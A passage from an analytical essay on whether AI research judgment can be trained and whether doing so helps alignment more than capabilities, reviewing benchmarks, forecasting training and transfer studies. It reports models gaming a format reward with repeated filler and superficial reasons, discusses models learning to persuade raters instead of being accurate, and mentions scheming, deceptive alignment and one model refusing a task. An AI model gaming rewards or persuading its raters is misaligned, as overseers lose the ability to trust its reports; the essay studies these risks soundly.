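Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A better setup might have helped, though another run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the same faults. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. The collaborators disagree about what caused these faults. Some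 would blame flawed reasoning or fixation on an early idea rather than poor judgment or a lack of creativity.

The study also doesn't compare the two fields. Neither project was an attempt to improve a frontier model, so the results can't show whether poor judgment harms alignment research more than capabilities research. But the agents struggled with ordinary machine learning research when nobody gave them a metric to improve, which suggests that a capabilities team needs more than engineers and benchmarks.

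### How often people step in

Companies can see the same thing in daily use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

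The intervention figure is only indirect evidence about judgment. A person might have stepped in to correct a bad plan, but might also have supplied a missing fact or changed the request. An AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many of the tasks where judgment matters most.

High-level planning also accounts for a minimal share of the text the agents produce. This is limited evidence, because a decision that determines a month of work can fit in one paragraph. It is more telling that the company expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, with computing power as another limit. If those tasks include choosing experiments, capabilities researchers will value judgment more as their agents improve.

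### Where alignment research gets stuck

David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute makes a similar prediction for alignment. Writing in March 2026, Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides research into four categories:

- **Specified execution**, such as implementing a published method or running a set of benchmarks
- **Open-ended technical work**, such as designing a new test for sycophancy
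- **Formalization**, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question that researchers can work on
- **Strategic judgment**, such as deciding which research directions matter

He expected AI to carry out nearly all specified alignment work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to make researchers perhaps twice as productive at formalization, with no larger gain for 18 months. AI can suggest 20 ways to formalize a problem, but he thinks a person still has to recognise which one captures the concern. Most of the research agendas he was considering had this difficulty. In three out of five, the researchers said they had not found the right precise questions.

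His examples include defining deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide different goals. The definition has to be precise enough for someone to write a test and be confident that it measures deceptive alignment. In the toy model, judgment and the test are separate sources of information, but here the test's validity depends on judgment, because a researcher who chooses the wrong definition will test for the wrong thing. This makes judgment more important in alignment than the formula implies.

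Africa also claims that good direction-setting becomes more valuable as execution gets easier, since each decision then guides more work. But if easier execution lets a team test 50 ideas instead of ten, and the test is accurate, better judgment becomes less valuable. In the toy model, the gain from it falls from 0.27 to 0.08. His claim holds where more experiments would not settle the question, as in much of alignment, and where a shortage of computing power prevents a team from running more of them, as in frontier capabilities research. The argument therefore supports investing in judgment, but doesn't show that alignment would get most of the benefit.

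He relies mostly on informal evidence from conversations with researchers and reports from AI companies, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin". His team's main job is setting research directions, which may affect how important he thinks that work is. He also graded the persona paper for Kirgis and colleagues, so his essay and their study are not fully independent.

*TASTE*, a later benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, measures one part of what he describes. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals that an AI system had written. When they judged the proposals individually, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If each researcher's scores correlate equally with true quality, and their errors are independent, this agreement implies a correlation (r) of about 0.31, though sampling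 error alone would allow anything from 0 to about 0.5. The toy model's values of 0.2 and 0.4 are therefore not unreasonable for human experts. The correlation could be higher for more varied proposals, because these all came from the same system and may have been similar in quality.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident and clearly preferred one proposal after discussion with a colleague. Other researchers agreed with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other systems' results were indistinguishable from chance. AI systems seem to have plenty of room to improve at predicting what experts prefer. But the benchmark doesn't record which proposals would have led to good research, so a system could score perfectly and still share every mistake the experts make.

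## Whether judgment can be trained where outcomes do not arrive

According to the argument, judgment is valuable in alignment research because tests there are weak. But people and AI systems acquire much of their judgment by making predictions and finding out whether they were right. If alignment researchers rarely find out whether their predictions were right, AI systems have little to learn from in the field where judgment is supposed to matter most. Capabilities researchers run thousands of experiments with measured results, and a developer can train a model to predict those results. AI judgment may therefore improve sooner in capabilities research than in alignment research. Premise 5 would then fail at its first step, and the unequal gains could also reverse premise 4.

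Recent experiments strongly support half of this objection by showing that models learn judgment from recorded outcomes. It is less clear how much of that skill carries over to questions without recorded outcomes.

### Predicting experiments before running them

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict, from descriptions of two research ideas, which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways to jailbreak a model, for example. The ideas and results came from conference papers, with 6,000 pairs used for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea that appeared after the model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 at first did no better than guessing, even with a tool that searched for related papers. After fine-tuning (further training on examples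 of the task), it chose correctly 77 percent of the time.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent), though this is a small sample. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. One of the five topics in the comparison with experts was alignment, so this kind of training can also be applied to alignment research when the ideas have benchmark scores.

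Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. They also tested the model on leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis, and on the conference-paper pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected.

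| Test | GPT-5, no special training | Small model trained to answer directly | Small model trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP leaderboards | 61.1% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| Leaderboards in other fields | 46.0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Conference-paper pairs | Not reported | 63.4% | 67.5% |

Outside NLP, the directly trained model lost its whole lead over GPT-5. Those pairs may be harder, since GPT-5's accuracy also fell by 15 points, but the trained model's fell by 31. Before training, the small model had scored at most 12.6 percent on them, so training did improve its accuracy. But a score that far below chance mostly reflects a tendency to choose by position, and part of the improvement came from losing that tendency.

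Newer frontier models can make useful predictions without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five of them to predict the score after each of 269 changes to small machine learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82 percent of the changes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual results. In the toy model of choosing among 100 ideas, a judge with that correlation would on average get 70 percent of the advantage of the best idea.

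That is far above the correlation of about 0.31 estimated for AI safety researchers on the TASTE benchmark, but the comparison isn't fair. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the changes make the score worse, which probably made good and bad changes easier to tell apart, and the models could read the code. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81 percent of the variation in results on one task and 2 percent on another. All five models underestimated large effects, which could be a serious weakness in capabilities research if a few ideas account for most of the progress.

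Records of earlier experiments improve such predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) covers more than 2,600 experiments on training and running language models, which together took over 171,000 hours on H100 chips. It measures selection regret, the gap between the idea a model chose and the best one available. Lessons from three earlier projects reduced this gap by 78 percent in a fourth, compared with no such experience. Adding past results could also improve the ranking of ideas more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. Frontier companies presumably hold the largest collections of these records, and nobody has an equivalent collection for the untestable questions in alignment.

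### What happens when the score disappears

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether judgment depends on feedback. In each of eight projects, a model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each researcher had 40 hours of computing on one chip. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as Opus 5.5, which refused one of the tasks.

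Every project had a quick, reliable score. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also made a version that hid the score and didn't explain how the final result would be calculated. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human results used for comparison came from the version with a score, so people's results might have dropped as much without one. Still, a drop of about half is roughly what we would expect if good choices depended heavily on feedback.

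The same results also weaken the objection. Opus 5 was about 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the models could see the score and about 9 times as efficient when they could not, so the improvement was not limited to tasks with visible feedback. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden result poorly.

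This is some evidence that judgment carries over to work without feedback, but the test cases were still close to work with feedback. Every case had a correct score, and the projects were ordinary machine learning problems. On TASTE, by contrast, only the best AI system did detectably better than chance at predicting which alignment proposals experts preferred. The two benchmarks measure different things, so they can't show how far alignment judgment lags, but together they make some lag seem likely.

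### Forecasting as a laboratory

A developer who wants to train judgment on untestable questions can start with questions that can be answered sooner. Finnveden's essay for Forethought describes how this might work for forecasting over three time ranges.

Some AI systems can write questions about tomorrow's news, others can answer them, and others can mark the answers against the next day's paper. This would produce enough data to train a forecaster by trial and error. For events 1 to 12 months away there is less data, but researchers can tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they do, see which way is most accurate, and train models on examples of it. For events more than a year away, outcomes arrive too late to train on, so people have to rate the reasoning, using what they learned from the 1-to-12-month forecasts about which reasoning to reward.

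Finnveden wants the lessons to be understandable to people. If arguments from analogy do badly in six-month forecasts, there is some reason to distrust them in ten-year forecasts. If a book-length prompt improves six-month forecasts and nobody knows why, there is much less reason to expect it to improve longer ones.

It takes many forecasts to learn even a simple lesson, such as which of two ways of reasoning is more accurate. If one gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and the other gets 65 percent, each has to be tested on about 700 independent questions before the difference is twice its standard error. AI systems could easily write that many questions, but a hundred questions about the same election are not independent.

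The typical failure is that the lessons don't transfer. The best way to forecast next year's interest rates may be a poor way to predict how a system smarter than its developers will behave. Finnveden also proposes having a team make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people who rely on them notice. If those people end up with terrible medium-range forecasts, he thinks we should assume that scheming systems could mislead us about long-range questions too.

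### Models that know only the past

Training a model only on old data could remove the wait for outcomes. Researchers can immediately score 30-year forecasts from a model that has seen nothing from the past 30 years. The same method might work for some alignment questions. A model whose data ended before the first experiments on whether models deceive their trainers could assess the arguments made before then, and researchers could compare its assessment with the results. But there are probably few such questions, and they are by definition the ones that became testable.

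The main practical danger is that the model learns something about the future. A web page with an old date may contain later edits. One forecasting project avoided this by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which meant giving up most of the web. Wrongly excluding an old page only wastes data, but wrongly including a new one can reveal the answer. To exclude information from the past century or more, developers would have to train the model mostly on artificial text, written by models that were themselves trained on present-day data.

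Finnveden suggests feeding a model its training data in date order, so that one training run produces many models with different cut-off dates. A company would have to commit to this before starting a large run. He therefore wants small trials first, to find out whether the ordering makes the final model worse.

Old data is less useful for studying how AI advice affects people, because they already know how the past 30 years turned out. Experiments on this have to wait for real events, so Finnveden thinks they may need to start soon.

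### Ratings, debate and metacognition

Where no outcome will arrive, developers can train a model on people's opinions instead. Finnveden suggests using feedback from successful forecasters, policy analysts and AI strategy researchers. The model can learn what these experts know, but it will also learn their mistakes.

Agreement among experts can make their opinions look more reliable than they are. In the study by Wen and colleagues, individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. The experts' majority was also wrong slightly more often than right, so a model trained on it would have learned to predict expert opinion instead of experimental results.

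In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to capture the judgment of a whole research community instead of relying on individual raters. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.6 percent for GPT-5.4, and it did just as well on papers published after its training data ended.

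Researchers cite papers for being useful or fashionable as well as for being right. In one example, the trained judge preferred a paper on optimization to one on producing training data because optimization methods stay relevant longer. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it isn't evidence that either paper is correct. Tong and colleagues then used the judge to reward another model for its research ideas, so any difference between popularity and truth became part of that model's training objective.

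Scalable oversight is meant to improve the raters. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and each gains by pointing out the other's mistakes, so a person may be able to judge a question they couldn't have answered alone. Another method breaks a long argument into steps, and a person checks a sample of them. Both methods fail if the person can't recognise a flaw when shown it. People can probably recognise a hidden fault in a computer program this way, but it is harder to recognise a flaw in an argument about what would follow from an agreement between the United States and China on AI. Finnveden warns that procedures that work in technical fields may not work for vague, political questions, and he wants experiments on both.

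*Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, proposes training metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. The paper argues that when wise people can't solve a problem by calculation, they rely partly on choosing well among rules of thumb. This includes noticing when they don't know enough and when someone else knows more. Ordinary training rewards a model's output rather than its reasoning, so the model can learn to imitate wise decisions without learning the skill that produced them.

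Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognise when a strategy such as admitting ignorance is appropriate, and then to carry it out. Another option is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer and to reward it only when both are right. The article is an opinion piece and reports no tests of these proposals. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that training may not be enough and that AI systems may need a different design.

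Poor metacognition is a problem in AI research. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This fault may be one of the easier ones to train away, because on scored tasks a developer can check which improvements were real. A model that learned from those tasks not to trust a single result might also be more careful with alignment experiments.

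A model may be rewarded for stating a strategy it did not use. Mule and colleagues rewarded some of their models for correct answers and for using a format that included reasoning. One model stopped reasoning but still received the format reward. After the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each answer. Another gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

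The model that gave superficial reasons was also the most accurate of their small models on both outside tests. A capabilities team could ignore its explanations and check its predictions against results, but an alignment team with an untestable question might have only the explanation to judge by.

### Learning to persuade the rater

With expert ratings, debates and stated strategies, a model can win approval by persuading the rater instead of being right. The long-range forecasts in Finnveden's scheme have the same weakness, since people have to rate those too.

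Training on a rater's approval may even favour persuasion over accuracy. Suppose a rater approves 90 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. Its approval rate is 65 percent. If the model learns to be right 60 percent of the time, the rate rises to 70 percent. If it instead learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that the rater approves 60 percent of them, the rate rises to 75 percent. Training on approval would favour the second change even though it doesn't improve accuracy, whereas training on outcomes would not reward it.

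Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers this problem most worrying for conceptual research, because people are poor at telling real clarifications from ones that only feel satisfying. It suggests research on self-play, in which AI systems improve by interacting with copies of themselves, as long as there is reason to expect more computation to bring them closer to the truth, but it offers no specific design that meets this condition. If developers use AI judges instead of people, they also need to know whether small errors in the first judges will shrink or grow as later systems learn from them.

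### Measuring judgment without an answer key

Some tests of judgment need no outcomes. If a model picks a different idea when researchers swap the order of the two, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if researchers don't know which. They can also test whether its answer changes when they reword an argument or attach a famous name to it. Wen and colleagues added the names of well-known laboratories to the losing ideas and found that their system's accuracy held up. Researchers could run similar checks on arguments about far more capable systems. A model that passes may still be wrong for other reasons.

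Other surface features are harder to rule out. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that their system might be relying on, such as whether an idea was more specialised, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3 percent of the time when the feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5 percent when it didn't. The system therefore did more than follow these features, though it may have relied on some of them. Researchers can only run this test where they know the outcomes.

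To test broader reasoning, Johnson and colleagues would start with methods psychologists use to study wisdom in people. A participant reads about a dilemma and discusses what to do, and raters score the discussion against criteria fixed in advance. For AI systems, researchers would have to write new dilemmas, because the originals may be in the training data. Other models could score the discussions if their scores matched those of human raters.

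Such a benchmark depends on how well its raters agree. The researchers' individual judgments for TASTE agreed barely more often than chance, so a benchmark made from them would have been mostly noise. TASTE includes only the clear cases, which raises agreement but leaves out many of the questions where good judgment would be most useful.

Researchers can also measure a system's effect on people. Finnveden suggests checking whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related questions with the system. He also suggests comparing how well it persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of claims in general. Both tests require questions with known answers, but they can detect the failure that approval ratings hide.

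### Which training is worth doing now

Forethought points out that human assessment will take up a larger share of development time as AI takes over the other work. Suppose a team spends 90 hours building a reasoning tool and 10 hours having experts assess it. If AI cuts the building time to one hour, assessment rises from 10 percent of the total time to 91 percent. Forethought expects this to matter little at first, because a tool can become fairly useful by relying on the underlying model's general judgment. It becomes a problem when developers want the tool to be excellent and can't tell which changes are improvements. Developers could prepare by collecting data that takes human time to produce, such as recordings of researchers' discussions as they work.

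Finnveden proposes two criteria for work that will still matter in several years. It should scale with computation rather than depend on human knowledge, since larger models tend to overtake methods built on hand-crafted expertise, and it should be work that companies don't already have strong reasons to do. He therefore advises against projects such as making AI agents better in general.

Training models to predict the results of machine learning experiments meets the first criterion but probably not the second, because any company with expensive training runs would benefit from it. Expert ratings of alignment arguments fail the first criterion, because more computing power doesn't produce more experts, but companies have less commercial reason to collect them. Finnveden's examples of work that meets both criteria are using AI to write and mark large numbers of forecasting questions, and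 running experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check.

He grants that short-lived improvements can still be useful, partly because the people who make them learn how to improve later models. But a funder whose goal is alignment would have little reason to pay for researchers to train their judgment on capabilities experiments. Even if that judgment carries over to alignment, companies will probably fund the training anyway.

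## Whether gains in judgment also speed up capabilities

Even if developers can train AI systems to judge untested questions better, premise 5 holds only if this helps alignment research more than capabilities research. The trained model may itself be better at capabilities research, or companies may copy the training method and use it on their own tasks. Researchers can check for the first effect by testing the model, but they can't learn from such a test who will copy the method.

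### Changing which abilities come first

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny wrote a proposal for Redwood Research that includes a plan to change what they call the capability profile, meaning which abilities an AI system has and how strong each one is. They want AI systems to gain the abilities needed for safety work sooner relative to more dangerous ones, partly so that people can hand safety work to weaker systems. They accept that this may speed up AI progress somewhat.

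The plan therefore aims to widen the gap between when AI systems can do the safety work and when they become much more dangerous. Suppose these dates would be months 30 and 36. If a project moves them to months 24 and 34, the gap grows from six months to ten, although the danger arrives two months sooner.

The abilities they have in mind include doing messy conceptual research, anticipating safety problems, and making strategic decisions with little feedback. They distinguish improving these abilities from making AI generally more useful, which they say would clearly speed up AI progress and is rarely worth doing for safety. They also see a case for pushing some narrow skills far beyond human level, such as writing proofs in the branches of mathematics that a formal safety project needs.

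To improve the profile, Greenblatt and Stastny would train models on tasks that demand similar skills and are easy to score, such as forecasting or games where the player is unsure how the world works. They would also pay for expert data and run experiments to test which kinds of training improve the abilities they want. They expect a lot of transfer between different kinds of training by the time handoff is possible. The plan needs that transfer because nobody can score the target abilities directly, but it could also make models better at capabilities research. Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect improvements in epistemics and wisdom to be very specific to safety work, though they think other changes to the profile might be.

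Strategy and conceptual research offer little data, so AI systems may need to learn from few examples as efficiently as top human experts do. This ability would be especially hard to confine to alignment research, because a system that had it and could also train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that handoff doesn't require this ability, but they aren't confident.

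### What companies will do anyway

Many profitable tasks are hard to check, so companies will do some of this work for commercial reasons. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that to cover a reasonable fraction of what handoff requires, but not enough. Companies may find it easier to train on checkable tasks and rely on transfer. Greenblatt and Stastny also distinguish feedback that a company could collect from feedback it can't ignore because revenue depends on it. Customers soon complain about an agent that writes bad code, but a company may never lose a sale because its model reasons badly about future AI risks. By default, AI systems could become very good at AI research and some kinds of profitable work long before they are much use for important safety work.

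Companies may even have a reason not to improve their AI systems' judgment. A system with better judgment might conclude that its developer is being reckless and tell the staff so.

People sometimes defend alignment research that also speeds up capabilities by arguing that someone else would soon have done it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He thinks RLHF initially mattered little to companies' results, and that others became more certain to develop it as it came to matter more. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this kind of argument dangerous because markets approach efficiency only when well-informed people compete hard, so an obvious improvement can go unused for some time.

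The defence also has a simpler problem, which is that if companies would soon have found a method anyway, publishing it does less good as well as less harm. Suppose a new method saves alignment researchers three days for every month they have it, and saves capabilities researchers four. Publishing it six months before companies would have found it gains 18 days for alignment and 24 for capabilities. Publishing it one month before gains 3 and 4, which is the same ratio. The ratio improves only if the two groups would otherwise have got the method at different times, for example because a company would have kept it from outside safety researchers.

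### The shared-bottleneck objection

The 2026 post on differential acceleration argues against such plans and quotes Greenblatt and Stastny's as an example. If the same weaknesses hold back both fields, as its author claims, a broad improvement in reasoning without ground truth would speed up both. A narrower target may not avoid the problem, because training on one skill can improve others. Training on logic problems has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics benchmarks.

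The critic's best-known example is the prompt "let's think step by step". It worked on many kinds of problem and helped lead to the training methods behind reasoning models, even though it only drew out reasoning that models could already do and might have seemed a harmless way to get better answers to philosophical questions. This is mainly an example of other developers copying and extending an idea, which keeping a trained model private would not have prevented. The critic thinks that even vague details of a technique may let others reproduce it.

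The critic also points out that supporters of this work can't consistently make all of the following claims:

- Progress on these abilities is easy, because companies neglect them.
- The abilities overlap with those that capabilities research needs.
- The work won't speed companies up, because they have already found all the easy gains.

A supporter could give up the last claim and say that easy gains remain where results are slow to affect revenue. That would fit Greenblatt and Stastny's account of commercial incentives. But then a successful project could give companies something they would otherwise lack, so the supporter needs evidence that the overlap is small.

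Even a small overlap has a downside if some safety work can't be sped up. Another researcher illustrates this with a model in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Suppose dangerous AI is 27 years away, and a project saves 500 person-years of the parallel work but brings the danger three years closer. Dangerous AI will then arrive in 24 years, before the four long pieces are finished, even though the project saved far more person-years than it lost.

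AI with better judgment might shorten some of the long pieces, but it probably wouldn't help a campaign to pause AI development as much. The critic adds that companies would have the best AI lobbyists and probably wouldn't use them to argue for a pause.

The critic makes a partial exception for philosophy, which is less likely to help automate AI research and is probably quite useful for alignment. It is still unclear whether anyone can make a model better at philosophy without making it better at messy conceptual thinking in general, and whether a company could use the same technique for research. The critic would reconsider if shown a method that had improved a narrow ability in language models without relying on a general mechanism that would work in other domains.

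The critic objects that such projects take an unnecessary risk when other alignment work, such as making models less able to recognise tests, looks equally promising. The critic doesn't claim to know that the projects do more harm than good.

### Whether wisdom is different

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong expects much smaller side effects. In an intelligence explosion, an AI system improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. Leong proposes aiming for a similar cycle in wisdom, preferably within a group of cooperating organisations whose people and AI systems make each other wiser. A wiser group would be better at recognising good advice and noticing which of its assumptions to question.

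He expects less spillover mainly because the wisest people aren't all exceptionally intelligent, so fairly weak models might be enough. He also thinks reckless developers are less likely to value wisdom and would be worse at producing it because their own staff would be part of the system.

Leong presents these as outlines of arguments he intends to develop, and he deliberately leaves wisdom loosely defined. He acknowledges that OpenAI's o1, which gets better results by reasoning for longer, makes it less likely that weak models will be enough. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments are also evidence for this, since research judgment improved along with other abilities between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.

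A commenter on a related proposal for wise AI advisers supports building them but thinks companies are likely to train for wisdom by default, because wise advice helps with everything, including much that has economic value. The commenter also expects much of what makes an adviser useful to come from simple prompts and the software around the model. After OpenAI released its Deep Research tool, Perplexity took only a week or two to introduce one that was nearly as good. If advice tools are that easy to copy, reckless developers could get them without being wise enough to invent them.

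Leong's claim is most plausible for advice that companies wouldn't pay for. The wisdom he describes includes coordinating safety groups and persuading people without manipulating them, and a capabilities team has limited use for either. But most definitions of wisdom also include choosing goals well and recognising bad plans, and a capabilities team would pay for both.

### What transfers in training experiments

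Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer between tasks with and without checkable answers. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. On mathematics problems, a program rewarded correct final answers. On open-ended chat prompts, a reward model (a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer) scored the whole response without a reference answer. They also trained one copy on both kinds of prompt, one after the other.

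| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 |

Chat training produced 93 percent of the gain in mathematics that mathematics training did, and 98 percent of the gain in programming. Mathematics training produced only 45 percent of the gain in conversation that chat training did. If chat resembles the judgment that alignment needs, the chat-training result counts against premise 5, because training for open-ended questions also produces most of the gains that capabilities researchers want. But the mathematics-training result supports Greenblatt and Stastny's worry that training on checkable tasks improves other abilities less.

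The result may differ for a frontier model, which has already had a lot of training of both kinds. The small model's mathematics score reached 76.4 with only 1,000 chat prompts. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts raised its conversation score from 34.8 to 61.2, but added only 2.8 points in mathematics and slightly lowered its programming score. Similarly, adding chat training after mathematics training raised the conversation score by 18.9 points and the mathematics score by 3.4, a gain that could be chance on a test of 500 problems. Much of the early spillover may therefore have come from drawing out skills the untrained model already had. Later training on open-ended tasks seems to have mainly improved conversation.

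Yin and colleagues tested only small models on single responses, and another language model judged the conversations. A higher conversation score means that the judge preferred the answers, not necessarily that the model had better judgment.

Calibration is a closer match. When a well-calibrated model says it is 70 percent sure, it is right 70 percent of the time. Default training may neglect calibration. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), rewarding only correct answers can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, because a confident mistake and a cautious one earn the same reward.

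Training can also improve calibration on subjects it didn't cover. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model on general-knowledge questions and reduced its calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) from 42 to 7 percent. On school mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the error fell from 32 to 3 percent. Training with a different reward also improved calibration on general knowledge, but the error in mathematics was still 33 percent, so a developer can't assume that every calibration method will transfer to new subjects.

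Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes calibration training on 12 models. Most of them scored best on general benchmarks before the training. This is perhaps the closest example here to the narrow gain the critic asked for, but it isn't conclusive. A few of the larger models improved on those benchmarks, and a separate measure of usefulness rose for 8 of the 12. Capabilities researchers would also benefit from knowing how much to trust a model's predictions, even if the model solved no more problems.

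Training a model in one skill can improve others, as the critic fears. In *Ask-E* (2026), a small model practised writing questions, with no feedback on whether its own answers were correct, and its average score rose on three of four mathematics benchmarks. But the gains were small. On one benchmark, the average rose from 54.2 to 57.2 percent, which is less than one more problem out of 30.

The way companies now train frontier models suggests that transfer is limited in these models too. Mechanize, which supplies training environments, says each one takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure in a frontier model. If skills transferred easily between tasks, companies would have less need for this piecemeal work. Limited transfer would reduce spillover into capabilities research, but it would also make practice on scored tasks less useful for alignment questions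 that nobody can score. Premise 5 holds only if the gains help alignment research more than capabilities research, and capabilities tasks are often more similar to the training tasks.

### Assessing a project that trains on forecasts

Projects that claim to improve judgment can differ in whether they also speed up capabilities. One might train a model to forecast elections, regulations and other world events. Policy analysts and people planning safety work would use it, but so would investors. These forecasts would help a capabilities team less than predictions about its own experiments would.

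The training is already cheap. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5, now an older frontier model, at about 5 percent of the running cost. Their error scores were 0.254 and 0.256. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues wrote training questions from daily news and published their models, code and data. Because the basic method is now public, nobody can keep it from capabilities teams, but one more project of this kind also adds little spillover.

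Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice also improved calibration on popular benchmarks, so at least that part of the skill transfers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has tested whether one trained forecaster's skill carries over to investing real money or to tournaments with experts. Even those uses are much closer to its training than reasoning about a future AI system is.

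Financial firms will pay for better forecasts even if safety funders don't. They have less reason to study which kinds of argument remain reliable when the outcome is years away, so a safety funder would do better to pay for that research.

The team can test whether the project is working by setting aside two sets of questions before it starts. One set would cover the results of unpublished machine learning experiments, and the other would cover alignment disputes that later experiments settled. For comparison, a second copy of the model would get the same amount of ordinary training. If forecasting practice improves the model's predictions about machine learning but not its answers about alignment, the team should stop.

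### Assessing a philosophy benchmark

A philosophy benchmark gives developers a score to improve, although it doesn't train a model itself. Its intended users are people who want AI help with conceptual safety research. One project aims to measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning, with philosophy as the typical case. Its organisers believe this helps safety more than capabilities.

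Companies probably won't have a commercial reason to build such a benchmark. But once someone publishes one, companies can quickly measure an ability they may have neglected partly because they couldn't measure it. The benchmark could then attract far more effort than its designers could provide. That would be good if the effort improved philosophy, but companies might also use the successful methods to improve their research agents.

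It is also unclear whether the benchmark would measure philosophy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same ability often ranked the models no more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format produced more similar rankings than benchmarks on the same subject. Accuracy on one social bias benchmark correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A philosophy benchmark could likewise measure general reasoning, or skill with a particular type of question.

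The designers can check this before anyone trains on the benchmark, by testing a few dozen existing models. If the benchmark ranks the models almost exactly as a programming benchmark does, the designers have no evidence that it measures anything separate, and they should redesign or abandon it. A different ranking isn't enough, because random scores would also produce one, so the results should also agree with those of a second philosophy test in another format. That test could use unpublished conceptual research, which Redwood Research suggests as a source of problems whose answers models haven't seen.

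The team could find another reason to stop once someone trains a model to do well on the benchmark. If the model improves as much at machine learning research as at philosophy, the critic is right in this case, and the team should not publish the method.

### Assessing a project that trains on experimental results

Training a model to predict the results of machine learning experiments has the most obvious use for capabilities teams. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment, and can use the computing power for one whose outcome is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this directly increases what the researcher gets from a fixed budget.

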